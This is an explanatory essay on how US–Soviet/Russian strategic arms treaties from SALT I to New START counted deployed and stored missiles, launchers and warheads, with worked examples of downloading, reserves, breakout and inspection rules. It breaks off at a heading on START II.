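# Deployed and Nondeployed Weapons in Strategic Arms Treaties: What Was Counted and What Was Left in Reserve

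## What it means for a strategic weapon to be deployed

Strategic nuclear weapons are long-range weapons whose warheads are carried by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) or heavy bombers. From 1972 to 2010 Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties limiting these weapons. Most of the limits covered deployed weapons, roughly those in place for use, and did not count stored warheads. The last treaty, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on the strategic weapons they deploy, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). In *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025, since updated), Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate that in 2026 the United States has about 1,930 warheads in storage and Russia about 2,604, including shorter-range ones.

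The effect of a limit on deployed weapons depends on how the treaty defines "deployed", and negotiators changed that definition from treaty to treaty. Anyone who drafts a limit on AI computing faces a similar problem, because they have to decide whether the limit covers only running clusters or also idle chips.

### The parts of a weapon

A warhead is the nuclear explosive. On a missile, it sits inside a reentry vehicle, a casing that protects it as it returns through the atmosphere. Each reentry vehicle holds one warhead, so inspectors can count warheads by counting reentry vehicles. The missile is fired from a launcher, which can be a silo, a heavy road vehicle or a tube in a submarine. A heavy bomber takes the place of both missile and launcher, and carries gravity bombs or nuclear-armed cruise missiles. The United States has kept land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy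 bombers since the early 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Negotiators could count launchers, missiles or warheads. Launchers are the easiest to count because silos are large and fixed in place, missile submarines are hard to hide in port, and satellites can photograph both. But counting silos doesn't show how many spare missiles are in storage or how many warheads each missile carries.

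Missiles are harder to count because they can be moved and stored indoors, so each one has to be tracked from the factory. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled ICBM or SLBM left its plant at Votkinsk, and every missile carried a unique identifier.

The number of warheads matters most because warheads do the damage, but they are hard to count because they are the smallest part of the weapon and sit hidden under the missile's nose. New START inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its reentry vehicles, which were covered to hide their design but not their number. Bombers are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of how many weapons they carry, because one aircraft can carry 16 to 20 weapons and on an ordinary day carries none.

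START I and New START described deployed launchers differently. START I, the treaty of 1991, referred to launchers "considered to contain" a missile. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department fact sheet, explains that under New START a launcher is deployed only if it actually contains a missile, so an empty silo is nondeployed. A test launcher is nondeployed even with a missile inside.

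### One warhead, from assembly to dismantlement

It can also be unclear when a warhead counts as deployed. The W78, an American ICBM warhead that entered the stockpile in 1979, is assembled at the Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas, which Pantex (2024) describes as the country's main assembly and disassembly site since 1975. (The plant completed its last new weapon in 1991, so every American warhead today is an old one that technicians maintain or refurbish.) A warhead on the assembly floor is clearly not deployed.

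A guarded truck then takes the warhead to a military depot, where it goes into an igloo, a type of munitions bunker. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons*, a handbook chapter on the stockpile, describes how planners work out the floor space for each igloo so that the warheads inside cannot start a chain reaction together. In ordinary speech this warhead is in storage and not deployed, but it may be in full working order, with fresh batteries, neutron generators and tritium, the radioactive gas that boosts the explosion.

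Next a crew mounts the warhead on a missile in its silo. The Pentagon calls this condition "active ready", and the warhead is now deployed under every definition.

A W78 warhead mounted on a missile does not stay there permanently. American engineers no longer test warheads by exploding them, so they take apart random samples from the force, usually 11 from each warhead family. If a W78 is selected, a crew removes it from the missile and replaces it with another warhead from a small working stock. The sample goes back to the Pantex plant in Texas, where technicians may reassemble it after the tests and send it to a depot as an inactive warhead. The sample is no longer deployed once it leaves for Pantex, but the number of deployed warheads hardly changes because a substitute has taken its position, so deployment depends on the position on the missile as much as on the particular warhead.

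If the Air Force later leaves that place empty, the warhead joins the reserve, where the U.S. Department of Defense sorts warheads by the work each would need before use. An "active hedge" warhead keeps all its parts and can return to a missile on a timetable set by Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces. An "inactive hedge" warhead has the same purpose, but technicians remove its tritium, which decays and is expensive, and must replace it before the warhead can be used. "Inactive reserve" warheads do not even receive design upgrades; they are a long-term precaution against a technical fault elsewhere in the stockpile. None of these warheads is deployed in the ordinary sense of the word, though an active hedge warhead differs from a deployed one mainly in its location.

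Retirement comes next. In the four-step process that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2006) sets out, officials first remove the warhead from the stockpile's books, which does not change it physically. It then goes to Pantex, where it remains a warhead until technicians separate the high explosive from the uranium and plutonium, sometimes years later. NNSA ships the weapon's second stage, called the secondary, to the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, and highly enriched uranium from secondaries can become fuel for Navy reactors. Most of the plutonium cores stay at Pantex, where Kristensen and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 are in storage.

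Bomber weapons do not fit this sequence. Neither country normally keeps bombs or cruise missiles on its aircraft. They are stored in bunkers, some a short drive from the runway, and different counts treat them differently. Kristensen and colleagues count the weapons at a bomber base as deployed. New START assigned one warhead to each heavy bomber, regardless of how many weapons were stored. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, Russia did not count stored bomber weapons at all.

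### Download, upload and a cut that destroys nothing

The gap between deployed and stored missile warheads exists mainly because a large missile can carry more than one warhead. After its main engines burn out, a small upper stage coasts through space, turns, and releases the reentry vehicles one at a time, each on its own course. American designers spent decades fitting the greatest explosive yield into the smallest warhead, which made room for more warheads on each missile. The Minuteman III, the American ICBM, can carry three. Under START I's rules, each Trident D-5, a submarine-launched missile, counted as carrying eight.

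A missile can be deployed with fewer warheads than it can carry. Removing some of its warheads is called downloading, and putting them back is called uploading. The Arms Control Association reported that the Air Force planned to download the Minuteman III from three warheads to one. The missiles and silos remained, and the Federation of American Scientists now counts a single warhead on each of the 400 deployed American ICBMs.

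A hypothetical state has 100 silos, each holding one missile with three warheads, and promises to cut its 300 deployed warheads to about 100. It could remove two warheads from every missile and either store those 200 in a bunker or dismantle them. Or it could scrap 67 missiles and their silos, keep the other 33 missiles fully loaded, and store the 201 warheads from the scrapped missiles.

| What one counts | Before | 200 warheads stored | 200 warheads dismantled | 67 missiles and silos scrapped |
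|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Missiles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Warheads actually on missiles | 300 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Warheads at a fixed three per missile | 300 | 300 | 300 | 99 |
| All warheads in existence | 300 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Stored warheads that fit on a missile | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The three cuts differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed, although a treaty that caps only the warheads actually on missiles treats them as practically equal. Only the state that stored its warheads and kept its missiles can return to 300 by reloading warheads it already owns. The state that scrapped its missiles has just as many warheads, but no room for the surplus until it builds new missiles and silos. Reversal depends on upload capacity, the number of stored warheads for which existing missiles and bombers have space. This equals the number of stored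 warheads or the number of empty places for them, whichever is smaller.

The fourth row shows an attribution rule, which assigns each missile of a type a fixed number of warheads regardless of how many it carries. A state that downloads its missiles therefore gets no credit, and the count overstates the number of warheads ready for use. This happened to the United States under START I, when it downloaded more missiles than the rules recognised. But a state also gains nothing by secretly uploading warheads up to the assigned number, because they are already counted.

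Breakout is a rapid increase beyond a treaty's limits, before the other side can respond. In the invented case, if each crew needed a day per missile, one crew would finish uploading in 100 days and five crews in 20. Either would be breakout only if the other side could not notice, decide and act within that time. If the other side has 200 warheads in its own bunkers, it can match the increase at a similar pace.

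### The case for counting only what is deployed, and the case against

Deployed weapons are the ones a government could use at once, so they bear most directly on the fear of surprise attack. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) argues that the readiness of weapons matters at least as much as the number of delivery vehicles or warheads. On that view, keeping a warhead in a bunker is already progress, because fetching it takes time in which diplomats can talk.

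Deployed weapons are also easier to observe remotely. A satellite can find a silo, but it cannot count warheads stored in a bunker. The first strategic arms agreements, in 1972, relied entirely on national technical means of verification, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, describes the search for limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Treaties since the 1980s have added data exchanges and on-site inspections, but national technical means still provide most of the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

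The same National Academy committee, however, wanted limits on every warhead, whatever its type or location, because they would make reductions harder to reverse and rapid breakout less likely. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, and a large store of ready warheads shortens that time.

A reserve does not prove bad intent, however. According to the Pentagon's handbook, a country can insure against the failure of a warhead type by keeping either a production line that can build replacements or a stock of spare warheads. The United States stopped producing new weapons in 1991 and has relied on spares since. These spares form the hedge, the part of the reserve kept against technical failure or a worsening political situation. But a warhead stored in case a design proves faulty could also be used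 for breakout, and the other side cannot tell its purpose from the warhead itself.

The threat a reserve poses depends on more than its size. The Arms Control Association argues that spare missiles mattered less under New START because the treaty also capped empty launchers, which left few places to put the spares. This argument is sound for missiles but much weaker for warheads, because a cap on launchers does not stop a country from filling the two empty warhead places on a downloaded missile already in its silo.

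The Academy committee advised that the next treaty cut each country to about 2,000 deployed strategic warheads within the existing rules. It recommended a short postponement of limits on stored and nonstrategic warheads so that negotiators could move quickly. No treaty between the two countries has included those limits.

### The treaties and the item each one counted

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Item counted |
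|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | 1972–1977 | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs, and heavy bombers |
| INF Treaty (medium-range, not strategic) | December 1987 | 1988–2019 | All ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range and their launchers, stored ones included |
| START I | July 1991 | 1994–2009 | Deployed missiles with their launchers, heavy bombers, and warheads by attribution rule |
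| START II | January 1993 | Never | Deployed strategic warheads |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT) | May 2002 | 2003–2011 | "Operationally deployed" strategic warheads |
| New START | April 2010 | 2011–2026 | Warheads actually on deployed missiles, one per heavy bomber; deployed missiles and bombers; launchers and bombers, deployed or not |

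## SALT and the INF Treaty: from launchers only to every missile

The SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) Interim Agreement of May 1972 limited launchers for long-range missiles but did not count the missiles themselves. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 ICBM silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The United States could go from 656 submarine tubes to 710, on no more than 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, on no more than 62. Each had to dismantle an older launcher for every tube it added. The treaty text, which the National Academies reproduce, also barred new fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972 and the conversion of silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones.

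Verification relied on satellite images, with no inspectors on the ground, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not missiles indoors, and the agreement did not limit missile production or storage. Either side could build as many spare missiles as its factories allowed. Each side could also put more warheads on its missiles, as the United States was already doing.

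### The spare missile next to the silo

A freeze at 1,618 silos limits the first salvo to 1,618 land-based missiles. But if crews can reload the silos, the total number they can fire depends on how many spare missiles are stored nearby.

SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, still counted launchers and tried to deal with reloading separately. In Article IV, published in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side promised not to supply its silo fields with more ICBMs than it needed for normal deployment, maintenance, training and replacement. Each also promised not to store ICBMs or build storage for them at launch sites beyond normal deployment needs, and not to develop, test or deploy systems for rapidly reloading ICBM launchers. The next paragraph of the article similarly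 limited weapons under construction to a number consistent with a normal construction schedule.

These promises kept spare missiles away from the silos. A country would have to haul spares from a remote depot to the silo fields, which takes time and might show up on satellite images. But the article left missiles in remote depots uncounted, and it used the vague word "normal" without putting a number on it. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1980s opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, observes that clear treaty wording had produced few compliance disputes and vaguer wording had produced more.

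American worries about reloading continued after SALT II. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* quotes a report of Soviet "contingency plans for reloading and refiring missiles" from silos that had already fired once. The main concern was cold launch, in which the missile's engine ignites late, so its exhaust damages the silo less. However, a contingency plan is weak evidence of a large stock of spare missiles, and reloading works only if the silo and its crew survive retaliation.

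### Every missile in the class

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 covered stored missiles from the start. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which were not classed as strategic weapons. Of these, the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, alarmed Western Europe most. Its American counterparts were the Pershing II ballistic missile and a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk cruise missile.

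The negotiators could have agreed on a cap instead. According to a negotiating history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), President Reagan proposed zero on both sides in November 1981, while Moscow proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. Washington later suggested an interim agreement at equal low numbers.

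General Bernard Rogers, NATO's former commander in Europe, wrote that Reagan proposed zero to calm protests against the new American missiles and that nobody then expected Moscow to accept. (The CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a file of briefing papers, includes his article.) His account suggests that ease of verification was not the main reason for the proposal, but he opposed the treaty and was not a neutral source.

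The treaty still distinguished deployed from nondeployed missiles, using their location. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that an intermediate-range missile was deployed if it was inside a declared deployment area, which contained one or more operating bases. It was nondeployed if it was at a factory, repair shop, storage site, training site or test range, or in transit. A spare at an operating base therefore counted as deployed. The United States had announced 108 Pershing IIs for West Germany but declared 120 deployed there, because the bases also held 12 spares. The higher number worried some members of the West German government.

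Both sides declared their holdings as of 1 November 1987. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* gives these totals:

| | US deployed | US nondeployed | Soviet deployed | Soviet nondeployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles (over 1,000 km) | 429 | 260 | 470 | 356 |
| Shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 km) | 0 | 178 | 387 | 539 |
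| Launchers, intermediate-range | 214 | 68 | 484 | 124 |
| Launchers, shorter-range | 0 | 1 | 197 | 40 |

Of the 2,619 missiles, 1,333 were nondeployed, so a treaty that counted only deployed missiles would have left out just over half of the total. The nondeployed share was almost the same on each side. Counting launchers would also have been a poor substitute, because the Soviet Union had 926 shorter-range missiles for 237 launchers, or nearly four per launcher.

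American intelligence had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union kept in storage. *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* (Los Angeles Times, November 1987) reported that Moscow had said it would eliminate missiles carrying more than 2,900 warheads. American analysts had expected at least 2,000, after allowing for some spares and reloads. Officials guessed that the difference came from further spares and reloads, and perhaps from old SS-4 missiles that the Soviet forces had retired but not destroyed.

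### Destruction and inspection

Under the INF Treaty text printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), each side had to move its deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination sites within 90 days of the treaty's entry into force, and its nondeployed ones within 12 months. Intermediate-range missiles were to be eliminated in two phases. After 29 months, each side could keep missiles deemed to carry a total of 200 warheads, with no more than 180 of those attributed to deployed missiles. At three warheads each, that allowed at most 66 SS-20s, including nondeployed ones. For the remaining seven months, until all of these missiles had to be eliminated, the treaty in effect capped the combined number of deployed and nondeployed missiles.

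By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The total is higher than the number first declared, partly because it includes about 80 Soviet cruise missiles of a type that had been tested but never deployed.

The INF Treaty did not require the two sides to destroy the nuclear warheads. Each side removed them before destroying the missiles, and Richter notes that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling the warheads. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's most persistent opponent, complained that Moscow could move them to long-range missiles. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, replied that he did not know whether this was feasible, because the missile systems were very different.

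Inspections depended on a list of declared sites, 133 for the Soviet Union and 34 for the United States. The list covered bases, factories and depots, including some sites that held no missiles or launchers, such as the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, according to data reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors could visit missile sites at short notice, and each side had to report moving a missile within 48 hours after the move was complete.

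Each country also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna. Votkinsk mattered because the SS-25, an ICBM that the treaty allowed, had essentially the same first stage as the banned SS-20. A State Department official told the Los Angeles Times that Senate conservatives would want to be sure the Soviets were not secretly building SS-20s in the SS-25 plants. The Americans at Votkinsk used an X-ray system called Cargoscan to examine missiles leaving the factory. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, records that Soviet officials blocked its use for 10 days in March 1990, until the Americans changed their procedures.

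### The dispute over the SS-20

Moscow declared 650 SS-20s. During the Senate hearings in early 1988, Helms said this was too low, citing the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that a draft DIA estimate was about 1,000, while the CIA's estimates were closer to the Soviet figure. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) quotes Helms as saying there could be up to 300 undeclared missiles.

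Nitze answered that the Soviet data were "on the whole" within the range of American estimates. He conceded that the treaty could not guarantee that no missiles were hidden in the Soviet Union, and said no verification system could. He argued that a hidden force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and would become less reliable every year because the treaty banned flight tests. Edward Rowny, another Reagan adviser, told the senators that without tests the Soviets could not trust such missiles for more than a few years. Both men were trying to win votes for the treaty, and neither offered test data to support that figure.

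The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 654 SS-20s, which is consistent with its declaration. This doesn't settle the dispute, because American inspectors watched Moscow destroy the missiles it brought to them, and the count would not have included another 300 if they existed.

### Whether zero is easier to check than a cap

One argument for banning a weapon completely is that it makes stored weapons easier to police. Suppose a treaty allows 650 missiles and a country secretly has 950. An inspector who finds a missile in a shed cannot tell whether it is one of the legal ones. To prove a violation, inspectors would have to count more than 650 missiles at about the same time, or the owner could say that they had counted some twice. Under a complete ban, finding one missile would be enough to prove a violation.

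The advantage of a total ban can be large if a country hides its banned missiles separately, but it is much smaller if the country keeps them together. If the country hides 300 missiles separately, and each has an independent 1% chance of discovery in a given year, the chance that at least one is found that year is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If all 300 are in one tunnel with a 1% chance of discovery, the chance is only 1%.

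A cap can have much of the same advantage as a ban if it comes with detailed declarations. When every legal missile has a registered location or serial number, a missile without one is a violation whatever the total. The INF Treaty worked this way before it reached zero. Hafemeister's list of Soviet violations includes two SS-12 missiles that American inspectors found at the Saryozek base when the missiles should already have gone for elimination, and SS-20s that were parked briefly outside the boundaries of two elimination sites. The Soviet Union could still keep both types at some locations during the elimination period. These were violations because the missiles were in the wrong place, which could be established without counting the whole force. START I later applied detailed declarations to missiles that the two sides were allowed to keep.

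A treaty that caps missiles cannot easily ban testing and production, as a total ban does. A country with 200 legal missiles has to fire one occasionally to know that they still work, and those tests would also show whether any hidden missiles of the same type are likely to work. Its legal bases could train crews for the hidden force and supply it with spare parts. Under a total ban, any such activity is evidence of cheating. This seems a stronger reason to prefer zero than the single missile in a shed.

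Even then, inspectors have to recognise a banned missile when they find one. Ground-launched and sea-launched American cruise missiles were essentially the same and came from the same plants, but the treaty banned only the ground-launched version. Decades later the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with the 9M729 cruise missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the State Department found Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2018. The finding required evidence about the missile's range, because a ground-launched missile with a range under 500 km was legal.

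The larger gap is a stock that is neither declared nor found. This happened under the INF Treaty, though not with the missile that worried Helms. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23s, a shorter-range type, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria and left them out of its declaration. That is nearly a third as many as the 239 it destroyed under the treaty. The United States first learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own.

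Finding the missiles did not establish a clear violation, because the treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles and Moscow said it had transferred these to allies before the treaty came into force. Washington concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had "probably violated" the rules on eliminating the reentry vehicles. Hafemeister writes that American negotiators had never asked about missiles in allied hands, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing missiles.

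## START I: attributed warheads and limits on stored mobile missiles

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that Washington and Moscow signed on 31 July 1991, required detailed declarations about the long-range missiles that both sides meant to keep. The treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* gave each side seven years from entry into force to reduce to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads. Ballistic missiles could account for no more than 4,900 of those warheads, and mobile ICBMs for no more than 1,100. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271, so each had to cut a little over 40%.

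The warheads in those START I totals were units of account, not physical objects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, which reproduces the official American commentary. If the treaty assigned eight warheads to a type of missile, every deployed missile of that type added eight to the total, even if it carried only five.

### Launchers that always counted as full

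START I treated almost every silo and submarine tube as if it held a missile. If a crew removed an ICBM for repair, the empty silo still counted as one deployed missile. The removed ICBM was treated as still in its silo, and so not counted again, as long as it stayed at the same base.

The rule applied early in a launcher's life. A new silo counted once builders had finished digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after they broke ground, whichever came first. A submarine's tubes counted from the day the submarine entered the water. If a silo counted before its intended type of missile had flown, the owner would have to declare that it held an older type.

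This rule made verification easier. A satellite can find a silo but may not be able to tell whether it is empty, and START I counted the silo the same either way. A state could not lower its count by moving missiles to a warehouse; it had to eliminate the launcher under agreed procedures.

The same rule produced some odd results, which the State Department listed in its 2010 fact sheet, *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*. After the United States deactivated the Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead ICBM, its empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. So did launchers awaiting demolition and the 96 old tubes on four Trident submarines that the Navy had converted to carry cruise missiles, although those tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile.

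The fact sheet also mentions that some submarine missiles in storage bunkers counted as deployed while others stored next to them did not. Only the number of tubes in the fleet determined the split. Suppose the Navy empties the 24 tubes of one submarine for a long overhaul and puts the missiles in a depot that already holds ten spares. Of the 34 identical missiles now in the depot, 24 are deployed, because the treaty counts them as still in the submarine, and ten are not.

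The State Department published this list while the Senate was considering New START, so it had a reason to make the older rules look clumsy. All the anomalies overstated the size of the deployed force, which put the owner at a disadvantage but did not endanger the other side. New START dropped the attributed numbers and counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018).

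### How many warheads a missile was deemed to carry

For existing missiles, the two governments listed the number of warheads attributed to each type in a memorandum attached to the treaty. They had agreed on most of these numbers at a summit in December 1987. For a new type, the number was the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner had flight-tested on it. If the missile performed the maneuvers for releasing a reentry vehicle without releasing one, that also counted toward the number.

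A state might still have tested a large missile with only one or two reentry vehicles to get a low warhead count, then added more later. To prevent this, the negotiators set a minimum count for most new types. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight, roughly the payload it can deliver, divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it and rounded down. The American commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg and a reentry vehicle of 100 kg. Forty per cent of 1,100 is 440, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads. About half the throw-weight of modern missiles goes to reentry vehicles, but Moscow insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient.

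Inspectors could then check that a deployed missile carried no more reentry vehicles than its assigned number without needing to know the exact load of every other missile.

The treaty's warhead total was close to an upper bound for ballistic missiles, but the negotiated rules for bombers left weapons out. The first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although each could carry as many as 20 of the missiles. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each and could carry 16. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the commentary, this could leave 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet cruise missiles uncounted. A bomber with only gravity bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

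### Why mobile missiles had their own limit

The number of stored missiles matters more for mobile launchers than for silos. Once a silo has fired, the other side knows where any reload would take place, and the crew needs special equipment to lower a new missile into it. A road-mobile launcher can drive away after firing, pick up a stored missile and fire again from somewhere else. Mobile launchers are also harder to count, and a spare launcher with a spare missile is a complete extra weapon.

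In 1991 the Soviet Union had two types of mobile ICBM, the road-mobile SS-25 and the SS-24, which could be fired from a train. The United States had none in service. But it had considered putting the Peacekeeper on trains, so the treaty classed it as mobile even though the Air Force kept it in silos.

The treaty set these ceilings for each side:

| Nondeployed item | Total allowed | Of which rail-mobile |
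|---|---|---|
| ICBMs for mobile launchers | 250 | 125 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 110 | 18 |

The second row included vehicles used for training and testing. A state that used both allowances in full and then broke out of the treaty could have put at most 110 extra missiles on launchers at once, with the other 140 as reloads. That is a substantial force, but the other side would have known its maximum size in advance.

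The cap of 250 was also the only provision in START I that could force a state to destroy a ballistic missile. Under every other provision, a state could meet its obligations by eliminating launchers and keeping the missiles. The cap had an exception, which in practice applied only to the SS-25. If Moscow retired the SS-25 completely and got rid of its operational launchers, it could keep any number of the leftover missiles, though only at permitted sites.

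START I did not limit the total number of spare missiles for silos or submarines, so both sides could still store most types of missile without limit, as they could under SALT I. The reasoning seems to have been that these spares were of little use without a launcher, and that launchers were easy to see.

### Keeping spares away from launchers

SALT II had banned systems for rapid reloading and relied on the word "normal" to limit spares near silos. START I set numerical limits on both. It defined rapid reload as putting a new missile into a silo in less than 12 hours, or onto a mobile launcher in less than four. Slower reloading was legal, so negotiators added rules to make reloading slow in practice.

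A base for mobile ICBMs could keep only two spare missiles and two spare launchers of each type at its maintenance facility, and had to store the missiles apart from the launchers. A silo base could keep either two spare missiles and six sets of loading equipment, or four spare missiles and two sets. The choice accommodated Soviet practice, while American bases kept only two spares.

Larger stores had to be at least 100 km from any base or deployment area for the same type of missile, although two existing Soviet depots were exempt. A convoy moving at 30 km an hour would need more than three hours to cover that distance, and crews would then still have to load the missiles onto launchers. The treaty also limited each side to 30 vehicles for carrying and loading road-mobile missiles, and banned such vehicles for missiles with several warheads.

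Road-mobile launchers were based in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. The treaty also limited garage space in each area to what the declared launchers needed, so there was no obvious place to hide an extra one.

### Tracking a missile from the factory gate

START I required tracking of each mobile ICBM from production to destruction, because either side could otherwise have evaded these limits by secretly building mobile missiles and storing them elsewhere.

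START I tracked mobile missiles from the factory by giving each side the right to monitor plants that produced ICBMs for mobile launchers. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, where Americans had been stationed since the INF Treaty, qualified because it made the SS-25. In the United States, the right applied to production of the Peacekeeper. Soviet inspectors were also stationed at Magna, Utah, but under the INF Treaty rather than START I. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* describes how monitors inspected containers, launch canisters and vehicles that left the plant.

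A missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the production plant. It carried a serial number that the owner could not reuse. From then on it could be kept only at certain kinds of declared site, such as a storage depot, a repair shop or a test range, or be in transit between them for up to 30 days. The treaty required 17 kinds of notification about movements, though a deployed road-mobile launcher could move within its deployment area without notice. Each side also sent the other a complete set of updated data every six months.

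Each side could carry out 15 inspections a year to check these updated records, with no more than two at any one site. The treaty allowed at most 50 storage and repair sites for missiles, because 15 inspections a year would have shown very little if a state could declare hundreds of depots. Neither side had more than ten such sites in September 1990, so the limit guarded against future growth.

Because nobody can see inside a missile canister, the treaty presumed that it held a missile from the time it left the plant where the missile was loaded until the owner launched the missile or removed it for elimination. Dummy missiles for training were an exception, and owners could keep them at undeclared places. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, a satellite could not tell a canister holding a dummy from one holding a real missile. The owner of a suspicious canister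 would be expected to offer some proof, possibly by allowing a visit.

The remaining danger was that one side might build mobile ICBMs in a secret factory. The negotiators restricted where each side could keep the large solid-fuel motors for these missiles' first stages. Even a single motor in the wrong place was a violation, which helped inspectors in much the same way as a total ban would have. Inspectors could also visit suspected sites to check for hidden assembly, but they could not catch a plant this way unless someone already suspected it.

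START I had less strict rules for silo and submarine missiles than for mobile missiles. They had to stay at declared sites when not deployed, but the treaty did not require serial numbers on them or monitors at their factories. Because the treaty did not cap their total number, there was less need for a full record of them to verify compliance.

### Taking warheads off under START I

Under START I, a state could lower its warhead count by downloading its missiles, or removing warheads from them, but only up to a limit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises the rule as allowing each side to remove up to 1,250 warheads without counting them. A state could remove more, but this would not lower its count any further.

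The United States could apply the allowance to the Minuteman III and up to two other missile types. The Soviet Union could apply it to the SS-N-18, a submarine-launched missile, and up to two others. For these other types, neither side could claim credit for more than 500 warheads in total at any one time, or more than four on any one missile.

The treaty also required a state that removed more than two warheads from a missile to destroy the old platform, the part on which the reentry vehicles sit, and fit a new one. For the Minuteman III, it required this after any reduction. The new platform was presumably meant to have fewer places, so that putting the warheads back would require new hardware as well as a crew.

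Here is how the rules would apply to an invented submarine missile that counted as eight warheads:

| Warheads removed from each missile | New count per missile | New platform required | Most missiles that fit within the limit of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | No | 500 |
| 2 | 6 | No | 250 |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | 166 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 125 |
| 5 | Not allowed | | |

All submarine missiles of the same type based on the same ocean had to be counted as carrying the same number of warheads, and so did all ICBMs of the same type at one base. An inspector at a base therefore knew how many warheads to expect on each missile. If the navy in the example had 200 missiles on one ocean, it could claim credit for removing two warheads from each, using 400 of its 500, but removing three from each would have exceeded the limit by 100.

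The treaty banned downloading for the SS-18, the heavy Soviet ICBM with ten warheads. After lowering another missile's warhead count, a state could not raise it again or flight-test the missile with more reentry vehicles than the new number. If a state claimed a reduction on an ICBM other than the Minuteman III, no new type of ICBM it built could count as carrying more warheads than the lowest number it had claimed. The same rule applied to submarine-launched missiles, except the SS-N-18.

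These rules limited upload capacity directly. Suppose a state had removed all 1,250 warheads it was allowed to and was at the ceiling of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads. Its missiles would originally have counted as 6,150, so putting them all back would have taken it about a quarter over the limit. New platforms would have made that difficult. This calculation assumes that the original counts matched what the missiles could physically carry, which was not guaranteed.

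The platform rule was weaker than it looks because the treaty did not define a platform, and the negotiators never agreed exactly what a state had to destroy or how to verify the destruction. Moscow said it had already reduced the SS-N-18 from seven warheads to three. Washington accepted the lower count, relying partly on a letter from the Soviet foreign minister, who wrote that the Soviet Union had destroyed the old seven-warhead front ends and did not intend to make more. Washington still counted the reduction of four warheads per missile against the Soviet allowance of 1,250.

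### How START II would have relaxed the rules

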